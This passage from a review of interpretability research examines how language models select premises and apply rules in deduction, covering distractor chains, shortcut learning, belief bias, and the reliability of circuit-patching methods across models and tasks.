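The first two rows describe different events, so the facts can come first in Qwen3-8B and after the rule in Gemma-2-9B without contradiction. Chen and colleagues' early stage takes place at the facts' positions, where the model has to connect A with "True". The fact-processing heads in *A Implies B* act at the end of the prompt and fetch a fact once the model has found the rule. Chen and colleagues' fact-retrieval heads do a similar job and are most common from the middle layers into the late ones, which agrees well with 57–62%.

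*A Implies B* also has a step with no counterpart in Chen and colleagues' task, which is to find the relevant rule.

For written proofs, Nguyen and colleagues found the same layer order, from matching conditions to ending premise selection, in all five of their models. They infer that this order reflects how the models work internally, not the format of the proof, because it differs from the order in which the models write their choices. That inference is doubtful, because the models make each choice in a separate pass through the layers.

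In the six-layer network, different layers handle different hops, and a single layer does both the matching and the application for a given hop. Nobody has shown that the pretrained models in the table repeat matching and application hop by hop like this. One-hop problems can't show repetition because they have no second hop, and Chen and colleagues' two-hop analysis doesn't separate the hops.

The studies of pretrained models agree in fairly general terms that information about individual statements becomes available before the layers that determine the answer, and that the model continues to read from those statements well into the second half of the network.

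### Early layers and early positions

The early processing of facts in Chen and colleagues' models seems to conflict with the lazy reasoning that Hong and colleagues describe in *A Implies B*, where little happens until the model has processed the question. Part of the conflict arises because "early" refers to layers for Chen and colleagues but to positions in the text for Hong and colleagues. Every position passes through all the layers, so the facts and the question are each processed in both early and late layers.

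When the facts come first, the model processes them at their token positions before it reaches the question. Even a model that delays deduction until the question needs this step, because it can look up A's value later only if it has already stored "A" and "True" in a form that an attention head can find.

The expression is a harder case, because information about the facts reaches the expression's closing parenthesis before the model reads the final "is". But when the prompt contains only one expression, even a model that computes only what it needs could start there. A better test would be a prompt with two expressions, followed by a question about one of them. If a probe could read the value of the other expression at that expression's last token, the model would have computed the value before the question showed whether it was needed.

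A different ambiguity arises when the prompt puts the expression first. The truth values keep their influence into the middle layers, possibly because the model stores them at their own positions until the final token attends to them. Alternatively, the model may evaluate the expression as it processes the facts, much as Llama-70B marked matching items in a list when the question came first. Patching a truth value's position can't distinguish these explanations, because it restores both the stored value and anything the model has computed from it.

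## When distractors, shortcuts and familiar content drive the answer

Most of the circuits described so far come from problems the models solved. Wrong answers can also help show which procedure a model uses, because two procedures that give the same answers on easy problems can fail differently on harder ones. For example, a model that follows the wrong chain of rules will give that chain's conclusion, while one that follows no chain may spread its guesses over several conclusions in the prompt.

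Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found guessing of this kind in a small transformer and, judging by its answers, in Llama-2-7B. Each chain in their task has two rules, such as A→B and B→C. The prompt ends with the starting letter, A, and the model must output C. Here is a prompt with one distractor chain, D→E and E→F, leaving out the arrows:

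```
A B D E B C E F A
```

The training prompts had five chains instead of two. The chains could interleave, but each chain's first rule always came before its second. The letters changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't memorize that A leads to C. The network had three layers with one attention head each. It also had MLPs, but skipping them left its accuracy nearly unchanged throughout training.

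### Guessing among the endpoints

During about the first 400 training steps, the network learned to output one of the chains' endpoints, with roughly equal probability for each. It could recognize C and F as endpoints because they come second in a rule but never first.

In the second layer, the position of each rule's second letter collects the first letters of all the rules so far. In the third layer, the final A attends equally to all of these positions. Each position raises the logit of its own letter and lowers the logits of the first letters it has collected:

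| Letter | Positions that raise its logit | Positions that lower its logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | B, E, C, F |
| D | none | E, C, F |
| B | B | C, F |
| E | E | F |
| C | C | none |
| F | F | none |

C and F tie for the highest score. The scores don't depend on the final letter, so they would be the same if the prompt ended in D. The network has found the letters that could be answers, but it has not selected a premise or followed a rule.

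Guo and colleagues measured these effects with the logit lens. At step 400, the vector retrieved from an endpoint raised that endpoint's logit by 7.14 and lowered those of earlier middle letters, such as B, by 1.55. It hardly affected middle letters that came later in the prompt, so the network was subtracting letters that had already appeared in the prompt rather than using pairs memorized in training. One subtraction doesn't cancel a middle letter completely, but the middle letters only have to score lower than the endpoints.

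The first layer's role at this stage is less clear. In the main account, each second letter attends to the first letter of its own rule, but in the description of the attention maps at step 400, every token attends equally to all earlier ones. The guessing should work either way, because the second layer collects the necessary letters.

### An abrupt switch to following the chain

At around step 800, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The network now answers the example in three stages:

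1. The first layer copies the first letter of each rule to the position of the second.
2. In the second layer, the final A searches for a position that holds a copied A. It finds the B in A→B and retrieves B.
3. In the third layer, the same position searches for a copied B. It finds the C in B→C and retrieves C, which is the answer.

The distractor chain has no effect because neither search matches D or E. The network chains forward one hop per layer, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network works backward from the goal. Guo and colleagues point out that a network could also use the doubling method, in which the position of C first copies A from the position of B, so that the final A can find C directly. Both methods need three layers for two hops, so the experiment can't show which one a network would learn on longer chains.

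To link the jump in accuracy to this mechanism, Guo and colleagues built a model with only three parameters. The parameter α sets how strongly a second letter attends to its first letter, β controls the search for B, and γ controls the search for C. They approximate the attention weight of an item with score u, when M other items have a score of zero, as

S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M).

The three weights and the loss are then

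w₁ = S(α, N),
w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N),
w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N),
loss = −log S(30w₃, V),

where N reflects the length of the prompt and V is the size of the vocabulary. With N = 23 and all three parameters at zero, w₁ is about 0.04 and w₂ about 0.02. The formula multiplies γ by both, so changing γ has almost no effect at first. A search for C is useful only if the network has already found B, and finding B is useful only if the search for C works. As each parameter grows, the others have more effect, which explains why progress is slow at first and then sudden.

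The three-parameter model's loss stayed flat for about 1,000 training steps, then dropped sharply as all three parameters rose together. The full network's loss had started to fall much earlier. Guo and colleagues conclude that guessing causes the early improvement and that the two-step search causes the jump. The simulation supports their explanation of the jump by showing that the three interacting steps are enough to produce one. The evidence about guessing is more indirect, because the researchers left guessing out of the three-parameter model but didn't remove it from the transformer and retrain.

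### Distractor chains in pretrained models

Guo and colleagues then wrote two-hop problems in English. In one template, A is B's father and B is C's father, and the model has to name A's grandchild. Other templates covered cities, languages, species and time zones, with invented names for places and species. Adding one distractor chain cut the probability that Llama-2-7B gave the right answer by about half, whatever the topic, as would be expected if the model split its probability equally between the ends of the two chains. With more distractors, the right endpoint was hardly more likely than any one of the wrong ones.

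A distractor harmed Mistral-7B's performance much less in *A Implies B*, where the model correctly began 96% of its proofs about the one-condition rule. But the prompt in that test included solved examples, and the question named the conclusion of the relevant rule, so the model could find the rule with one search. In Guo and colleagues' test, the question names the start of the chain, and finding the answer takes two searches.

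Results from the small network suggested that if Llama-2-7B learned to follow the chain that starts at the queried name, it should be able to ignore any number of other chains, even if it had seen only one distractor at a time in training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each. Afterward, it gave the right answer with high probability on prompts with up to five chains.

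The evidence for Llama-2-7B is only behavioural, because the researchers did not look for the attention heads involved. The fine-tuned model has evidently learned to use the queried name, but it could do so by doubling or by some other search. Likewise, the original model could guess between endpoints without the scheme of adding and subtracting letters.

Three other models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, behaved much like Llama-2-7B with one distractor. With more distractors, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the right answer a higher probability, and OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that these first two models are close to the kind of jump seen in the small network. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and had to answer without written steps, so the results don't show how well current models handle distractors.

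### Counting letters instead of following rules

Guo and colleagues' small network learned to follow chains from final answers alone. On chains of up to five rules, Maltoni and Ferrara's full nanoGPT only memorized its training examples when it had to give the verdict alone, and enlarging the training set from about 4,000 to 150,000 examples didn't help. Depth was not the obstacle, because the model's six layers are enough to copy the letters and then take five hops.

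An earlier version of their data gave a more surprising result. A model with only two layers and two heads per layer learned to give correct verdicts on new problems without writing any steps. When Maltoni and Ferrara examined it, they found no induction heads. Further tests showed that it was counting the distinct letters in the prompt. These two problems show why that worked:

```
C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E | A>F
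E>F, C>K, B>C, A>B, D>E | A>F
```

The first contains six different letters, and the answer is yes. The second contains seven, because the generator broke the chain by inserting K, and the answer is no. In the earlier data, every positive problem had a complete five-rule chain and only negative ones had an extra letter, so the number of letters always predicted the answer. In the later data, positive problems with shorter chains also contain seven letters, so the count no longer reliably predicts the answer.

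A model trained on the earlier data with written steps still learned to complete and chain rules. The same shortcut was available, but counting letters can't produce the rules the model has to write out.

A comparison with Guo and colleagues' network suggests that the lack of written steps is only part of the explanation. Their network had to name the right endpoint, which is harder to do by accident than answering yes or no correctly. It needed only two hops, and it trained on about five million prompts, with new ones at every training step.

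### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model selects well either. InstructGPT's proof about Alex, described earlier, went wrong at a valid step that led away from the question. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He call such a step misleading and checked how often proofs failed this way.

On five-hop problems about invented creatures, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps followed strictly from the rules. But its accuracy fell to chance when the prompt listed the rules in the reverse order of the proof. In failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid but misleading step. The longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. Smaller models more often went wrong by skipping steps or drawing invalid conclusions.

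The errors suggest that InstructGPT could match and apply rules but often chose among them without regard to the goal. Because this evidence is only behavioural, it can't show whether the model failed to look ahead or looked ahead and got the wrong result. It also comes from 2022 models.

### Unneeded and invented premises

*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) tested premise selection on its own. Each prompt has about 40 statements, such as "All a are b" or "Some a are not b", with made-up words in place of the letters. Given a conclusion, the model must list the smallest set of statements that proves it, which means selecting premises for the whole proof at once rather than just the next step. After fine-tuning, FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini both chose the right set about 94% of the time.

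The researchers then left either the shortest or the longest chains out of the training data and tested the models on the missing lengths:

| Chains tested | Training data | FLAN-T5-base | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | all lengths | 99% | 98% |
| Short | without short chains | 84% | 76% |
| Long | all lengths | 79% | 83% |
| Long | without long chains | 80% | 82% |

Leaving out the long chains made almost no difference, but leaving out the short ones hurt performance substantially. A long proof uses the same kinds of steps as a short one, so a model that had learned the steps separately should have handled both.

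Some errors came from selecting too many statements. On the shortest chains left out of training, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy would have been 26 percentage points higher if the researchers had accepted sets that contained a valid proof plus unneeded statements. These sets averaged about five extra statements. Training on longer proofs may have taught the model to write long lists.

In other cases, the selected statements didn't prove the conclusion. Depending on the model and training data, only 18% to 35% of these wrong selections consisted entirely of statements from the prompt. The rest included invented statements, usually made from words in the prompt.

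Vargas Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the models confuse proofs that have similar conclusions. "Some b are c" follows from "All a are b" and "All a are c", as long as at least one a exists. It also follows from "All a are b", "Some a are x" and "All x are c". The models sometimes attempted the second kind of proof when the prompt supported only the first, and made up the missing premises. Familiar content can't explain this, because the words were meaningless. The errors are consistent with the models choosing a proof pattern based on the form of the conclusion, but this study, too, examined only the models' behaviour, not their internal activity.

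### Familiar words in a syllogism

When the words have meanings, a model can draw on what it learned in training. Saparov and He replaced their invented creatures with real categories in some problems. When the statements were true, InstructGPT's accuracy was much higher than with invented creatures and didn't drop between three and five hops, apparently because the model could use its knowledge to skip steps. When the statements were false, as in "All mammals are cats", accuracy was only slightly lower than with invented creatures.

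*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* reports a different result for short syllogisms. Kim, Valentino and Freitas compared syllogisms written with letters to ones written with real words. The real-word syllogisms used either true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", or false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". The table shows how often several small models preferred the right ending ("mortal" or "blond") to the middle term ("humans" or "people").

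| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The Llama and Qwen models were less accurate when the premises were false, which is the usual form of belief bias, while the Pythia models were more accurate. Real words also made the task harder for four of the five models, even when the premises were true.

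One reason may be that knowing the facts doesn't help a model choose the right answer in these examples. "All men are humans" is as true as "all men are mortal". In the false example, the facts favor the wrong answer, because pilots are people but are not all blond.

In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit that suppresses the middle term was not sufficient when the premises were false, so other heads must affect the answer in those cases.

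The researchers changed only the subject, such as "men", which should have no bearing on the choice between "mortal" and "humans". When the subject was a letter, the logit difference did not change on average (0.00 ± 0.64), though the spread shows that individual letters had some effect. When it was a word, the logit difference fell by 0.66 ± 1.27. Kim and colleagues report this as a change of about 300%, which is so large because the original difference was only about 0.22, meaning the two answers were almost equally likely to begin with.

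Kim and colleagues argue that the sensitivity to words comes from additional attention heads that carry knowledge from pretraining. The subject test measures only the output, so it shows that the subject affects the answer but does not identify those heads.

### Heads that respond to content

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, searched for such heads using everyday cause and effect instead of formal deduction. One problem reads "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali", and the choices are "North of" and "South of". Turning around doesn't change the answer, and neither should replacing the painting with Chicago. Yet people got 64% of the problems about distant places right and 58% of those about nearby objects. The model Gemma-4-12B leaned toward the wrong answer on both kinds, more strongly for nearby objects.

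The researchers classified Gemma's attention heads using six variants of each problem. Three variants changed the relation and therefore the answer, for instance by replacing "North" with "South". The other three changed only irrelevant content, for instance by replacing "painting" with "mountain". For each head, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the head's output came from a variant instead of the original. They call a head abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation has the larger effect, and content-sensitive if changing the irrelevant content does. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

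They then set growing numbers of heads to zero, up to half of the model's heads, and measured how closely its answers still followed the pattern of human successes and errors. Removing content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random heads did. The difference between the two types also appeared across 15 models, where it was nearly 12 times its standard error.

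However, matching human answers is not the same as reasoning correctly, because people's answers depend heavily on content. In a follow-up test, 79% of people correctly chose "colder" for coffee left on a table while someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% did so for stew. Heads that carry content are therefore likely to matter for matching human answers, regardless of how much they help models answer correctly. When Studdiford and Lupyan instead measured the models' preference for the right answer, removing content-sensitive heads still reduced it more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads, but the difference was only about twice its standard error.

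The method also overlooks some kinds of head. To cover many models, the researchers estimated each head's direct effect on the logits, which misses heads that work through later ones. It could easily miss rule-locating heads like those in *A Implies B*. The ranking subtracts one sensitivity from the other, so a head that responds strongly to both the relation and the content would rank low on both lists.

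### Disturbed rules or patterns throughout

Kim and colleagues conclude that models learn a mechanism for syllogisms that works for any content, and that knowledge from pretraining then interferes with it. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models, like people, mostly match patterns in everyday reasoning, and that the content is part of the pattern from the start. They found heads sensitive to the relation, so they don't claim that models lack abstract representations. They note that some stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got about 90% of the answers right, compared with 71% for people, but resembled people less.

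Each conclusion fits the task it came from better than it fits the other task. The syllogism circuit remains necessary when words replace letters, which would be hard to explain if the model used a separate pattern for each kind of content. But the everyday problems need knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. To work out whether soup on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, a model has to know about soup, tables and stoves, so content-sensitive heads should matter there even if the model applies rules perfectly.

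Part of the disagreement is about what counts as pattern matching. Guo and colleagues' network finds C by matching identical letters, as an induction head does. This kind of pattern matching works for any letters and follows the rules in the prompt. The mechanism that Studdiford and Lupyan have in mind instead responds to the particular things mentioned and what usually happens to them.

Deduction problems that state every rule would be a fairer test because the right answer never depends on outside knowledge. Researchers could vary the relation and the content separately, as Studdiford and Lupyan did, and measure how removing each type of head affects accuracy. If models follow rules and content only interferes, removing content-sensitive heads should improve accuracy on problems with false premises. If content is part of the pattern that produces the answer, removing those heads should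 reduce accuracy.

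## How well the findings hold across methods, models and tasks

Much of the evidence about pretrained models comes from experiments in which researchers alter an attention head, see the answer change, and conclude that the head performs a particular step, such as finding the rule. The change shows that the head affected the answer in that experiment, but it doesn't establish what the head does. Several groups have tested such conclusions, mostly on simpler tasks than deduction. The most common task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads text such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" and should write "Mary".

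### Backup heads

An attention head can matter even if it scores close to zero when researchers remove it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, certain heads copy the right name to the output. Other heads do little until researchers remove the first group, and then take over the copying.

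*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how often other components compensate when an attention head's activation is replaced. The researchers compared each head's direct contribution to the output with the change in the output after the replacement. If the change was smaller than the contribution, other components had made up part of the loss. Many heads in later layers showed this effect across model sizes and families, but the compensation was imperfect.

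Backup heads are more likely to lead researchers to overlook a head than to assign it the wrong role. In Mistral-7B, for example, two rule-locating heads stood out only when *A Implies B* patched their whole group. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that backups explain why their reading heads had weaker effects than their decision heads. They also suggest that removing all three sets of reasoning heads did more harm on the MMLU exam than removing one because, with only one set gone, the reading heads in the other two could still compensate.

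### Zeros, averages and activations from other prompts

The value that researchers put in place of an activation can decide the result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He selected 12 MLP neurons that mattered when he set them to zero, then tried other replacements:

| Intervention | Drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers |
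|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Use their average over other capital questions | about 0% |
| Use their values from another capital question | about 0% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | about 0% |

The selected neurons' activations are nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference from their average of only 0.12. Removing this nearly constant signal does harm because the model depends on it, but the signal doesn't appear to carry information about a particular capital. The neurons still passed two common checks, as they mattered more than random neurons and zeroing them lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions.

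When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed heads, some of the damage to proofs could have had the same cause. But they had selected those heads by patching, where a constant signal has no effect, so the heads must also carry something that varies between prompts.

Using activations from another prompt has problems too. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined published circuits for IOI and for a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 completes a range of years. When they used activations from an altered prompt, replacing the whole model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when they used zeros. Activations from two different prompts may be incompatible. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to evaluate it.

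### Steps defined by the corrupted prompt

Researchers often name a step after the difference between their clean and corrupted prompts. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, change a fact and apply the label "premise selection" to the heads that respond just before the choice. The label is right only if the change affects that step and little else.

Yavuz tested a similar inference with two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first hop identifies the main character, Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model is asked only for the first-hop answer. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the first-hop answer on 28 of 32 questions. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect.

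When Yavuz used activations from an unrelated two-hop question, the logit difference between the right answer and the first-hop answer still fell by 85% to 92%, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching first-hop question. (A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the first-hop answer.) Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, whatever the new activations contain, so the effect alone doesn't show that the neurons hold the result of the first hop.

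A similar control would help with deduction. Researchers could patch the premise-selection heads with activations from a prompt in which an unused fact has changed but the right premise is the same. If the heads carry only the choice of premise, the answer should stay the same.

The choice of corruption also affects the size of the circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. About 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) came from the combination of how activations outside the circuit were replaced and how the prompts were corrupted.

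### Several circuits for one behaviour

Mahale's circuits also led to contradictory conclusions. The most common, from 41% of the settings that produced a circuit, was that the behaviour involves many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it involves few components, mainly in late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether their main layers were early, middle or late. Random circuits differed more often, at 38%, so the discovered circuits carry some information. More than half of the settings produced no circuit, and about half of the rest used the same metric, so these percentages depend partly on which settings produced one.

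*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched more directly for a second IOI circuit in GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, while random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every example. Unlike backup heads, the second circuit didn't depend on researchers first damaging the usual route.

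The same problem can arise with small groups of neurons. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of his 12 neurons for each two-hop question. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to reverse Qwen3-1.7B's preference for the right answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This was more common when the model initially preferred the right answer only weakly.

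Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that the procedure a network uses can be ambiguous, as well as the circuit that carries it out. They trained tiny networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The networks were small enough to test every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and different sequences of logic gates passed the same intervention tests with perfect scores.

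Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. But the claim that a model finds the rule before it looks up the facts describes one particular procedure, so the evidence for it has to rule out others.

Some circuits hold up better than others. Shi and colleagues applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

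| Circuit | Performs as well as the full model | No relevant information remains after removal | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into networks by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The first test is especially strict. A circuit that recovered 94% of the logit difference on every problem would fail it, because the full model would always do better. The IOI and greater-than circuits were still closer to the full model's behaviour than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections. The induction result gives some support to accounts of deduction that rely on matching letters, although that circuit came from a toy transformer.

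### Controls, new data and agreement between methods

Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that different circuits may be samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, much as induction heads do, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data.

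The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use separate mechanisms for copying from the prompt and recalling memorized pairs, and the tests detected the difference.

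Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about his IOI circuits, whose behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and changed the data, while Mahale changed the method. If this explains their different conclusions, comparing circuits found with the same method is safer than comparing layers or heads across studies that used different methods.

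Some of the variation reflects real differences in what the model does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that changing the sentence template activates different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped. Wu and colleagues also found that a better way of scoring connections made circuits more stable across new examples from the same template.

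*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes much of the remaining instability to averaging component scores over a limited number of prompts and then applying a cutoff. Small changes in a component's score can move it in or out of the circuit. The components near the cutoff could change while a stable core remains.

Nguyen and colleagues addressed several of these concerns. They reworded the proofs and removed random heads from the same layers for comparison. They also ranked heads on one set of problems and tested them on another, so the results don't depend on a lucky sample. But none of these checks establishes which step a head performs, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons illustrate.

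Claims about what a head does are more credible when different kinds of evidence agree. In *A Implies B*, patching queries, keys and values separately gave results that fit where the heads attend, which supports labels such as "rule-locating" better than a single patching score would. For induction in small models, the weights also confirm the matching and copying.

### Which models and problems researchers have studied

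In 2026, Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier mechanistic study of propositional logic, *A Implies B*. The table also includes the main studies of closely related tasks.

| Study | Model and size | Training | Hops | Silent or written | Text of the problems | Components examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltoni and Ferrara | 2 layers, 0.14 million parameters | on the task | up to 5 | written | letters | attention (no MLPs in the model) |
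| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 layers, 1.2 million | on the task | up to 15 | silent search, written path | numbers | heads, residual stream |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 layers | on the task | 2 | silent | letters | mainly attention |
| Kim and colleagues | mainly GPT-2 Medium, 345 million | pretrained | one syllogism | silent | letters and words | heads, residual stream |
| Dutta and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2 7B | pretrained | 2 | written | English with invented words | heads |
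| *A Implies B* | 3 models, 7 to 27 billion | pretrained | 1 | silent, before a short proof | letters in simple sentences | heads, some MLP tests |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 models, 4 to 30 billion | pretrained | several | written | letters, with some tests in English | heads |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 models, 7 to 14 billion | pretrained | 1 or 2 | silent | letters | heads, MLPs by layer |

The studies with the longest deduction chains use small networks. Nguyen and colleagues' proofs take several hops, but each patching experiment covers a single choice. None of the table's experiments on pretrained models examines how a model detects a mistake in a long proof and backtracks.

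Most problems use letters or short, regular sentences. In ordinary prose, a rule may have no "if" or "then", and the same fact may appear in different words, so matching identical tokens isn't always enough.

Failed reasoning has also received little attention. Chen and colleagues study only successful reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues feed the model a correct proof up to the point where they patch. The models make many errors that could be studied when they write their own proofs on these synthetic problems. Qwen3-8B gets about 65% of the steps right, and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

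The role of MLPs in applying rules also remains unclear. Yavuz's two-hop experiments study individual MLP neurons, but the models in them recall facts from training rather than apply rules stated in the prompt.

### Heads and key sentences in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or on text written by another reasoning model, which is called distillation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become active through this training. Training on written solutions activated many heads, which mostly stayed active. Reinforcement learning activated fewer, and these switched on and off as the reward changed.

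Park and colleagues tested whether the new heads mattered by setting roughly five to ten of them to zero in two distilled models and giving the models mathematics exams. They did the same with heads that were active only in the original model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Heads removed | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
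| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads from the original model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |

These results don't show that the new heads are essential for reasoning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop corresponds to one problem and the larger model's gain to four. On AMC, removing the original model's heads hurt the smaller model more than removing the new heads did.

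Another problem is that some of the heads may help produce a style of writing. The prompts Park and colleagues used to find them contrasted the opening of a reasoning model's response, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the opening of an ordinary model's response. Circuits also vary from sample to sample, so it would help to know how many heads seem new when researchers search the same model twice.

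Another approach is to find the sentences that matter most in a chain of thought. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz did this for legal cases written in ordinary prose, during a five-day student project. They replaced one sentence in the model's reasoning with an alternative, let the model continue many times, and checked how often the verdict changed. The most important sentences were usually those where the model recalled facts of the case. *Thought Anchors*, the earlier paper whose method they followed, had found that the key sentences in mathematical reasoning were usually those where the model made plans or dealt with uncertainty.

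JeaniceK and colleagues also looked for "receiver heads", which keep attending to the same few earlier sentences. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these heads were mostly in layers 19 to 31, which overlap with the layers of the main decision heads in Llama-3.1-8B, though the heads themselves may not be the same. Attention was a poor guide to importance, as the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on the verdict was only 0.23.

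In another test, JeaniceK and colleagues removed earlier sentences and measured the effect on later ones. Some sentences affected others much further on, but the linked sentences often shared phrases, so the model may have been copying. Different measures of importance picked out different sentences, whereas *Thought Anchors* had reported close agreement. The researchers used different models for different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. The task involves weighing ambiguous evidence, so it doesn't test deduction, though it does narrow the gap in evidence about ordinary prose.

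### COMPASS and the signal for a correct answer

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) found a small set of heads that can greatly improve answers to mathematics problems. (This is not the Dutta who led the 2024 study of Llama-2.) They told models to answer without showing work and recorded each head's output at the end of the prompt. For each head, they calculated θ, the direction from its average output before wrong answers to its average output before right ones.

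Many heads have outputs that distinguish right from wrong answers, but pushing them along θ doesn't always help. COMPASS therefore gives each head the score

s = (p₊ − p₋)ᵀ W_U W_O σθ.

Here σ is the spread of the head's outputs along θ, W_O maps the head's output into the residual stream, and W_U converts the residual stream into logits. The vectors p₊ and p₋ give the frequency of each first token in right and wrong answers. A high score means shifting the head's output along θ favors tokens that tend to begin right answers.

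Pushing the eight highest-scoring heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 88.0% for Gemma4-12B. The choice of heads matters, because pushing random heads from the same layers gave almost no improvement on a harder set of problems.

The examples suggest that the method works because pushing the heads makes the model start writing out a short solution, despite the instruction to answer directly. Right answers often begin with "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong answers often begin with a dollar sign. The selected heads are in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, where they can affect the next word but the model has almost no layers left for further silent reasoning.

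COMPASS is therefore better evidence about what makes a model start writing out its reasoning than about how it selects premises or applies rules. The researchers tested only mathematics problems and left the question of why these heads matter to future work. They could test whether the heads are relevant to deduction by intervening on them while a model is already writing a proof. The proportion of correct steps should rise if the heads carry a more general signal about correct reasoning, but barely change if they only encourage the model to write out steps.

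### The distance from frontier models

In 2024, *A Implies B* described its models as frontier models. The largest of them, Gemma-2-27B, has 27 billion parameters. The largest model in the table, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. An exact comparison with the strongest models of late 2026 is impossible because the companies behind them don't publish parameter counts. But DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Gemma-2-27B.

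The difference in ability is also large. On HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, *COMPASS* reports 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B with written reasoning and 69.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, which is smaller and a generation older than OpenAI's best model in late 2026. Larger models may use the same kinds of head, but Gemma-2-27B already appears to do more in parallel than Gemma-2-9B. Outside researchers usually can't check the strongest models directly, because patching requires access to internal activations, which companies rarely provide.
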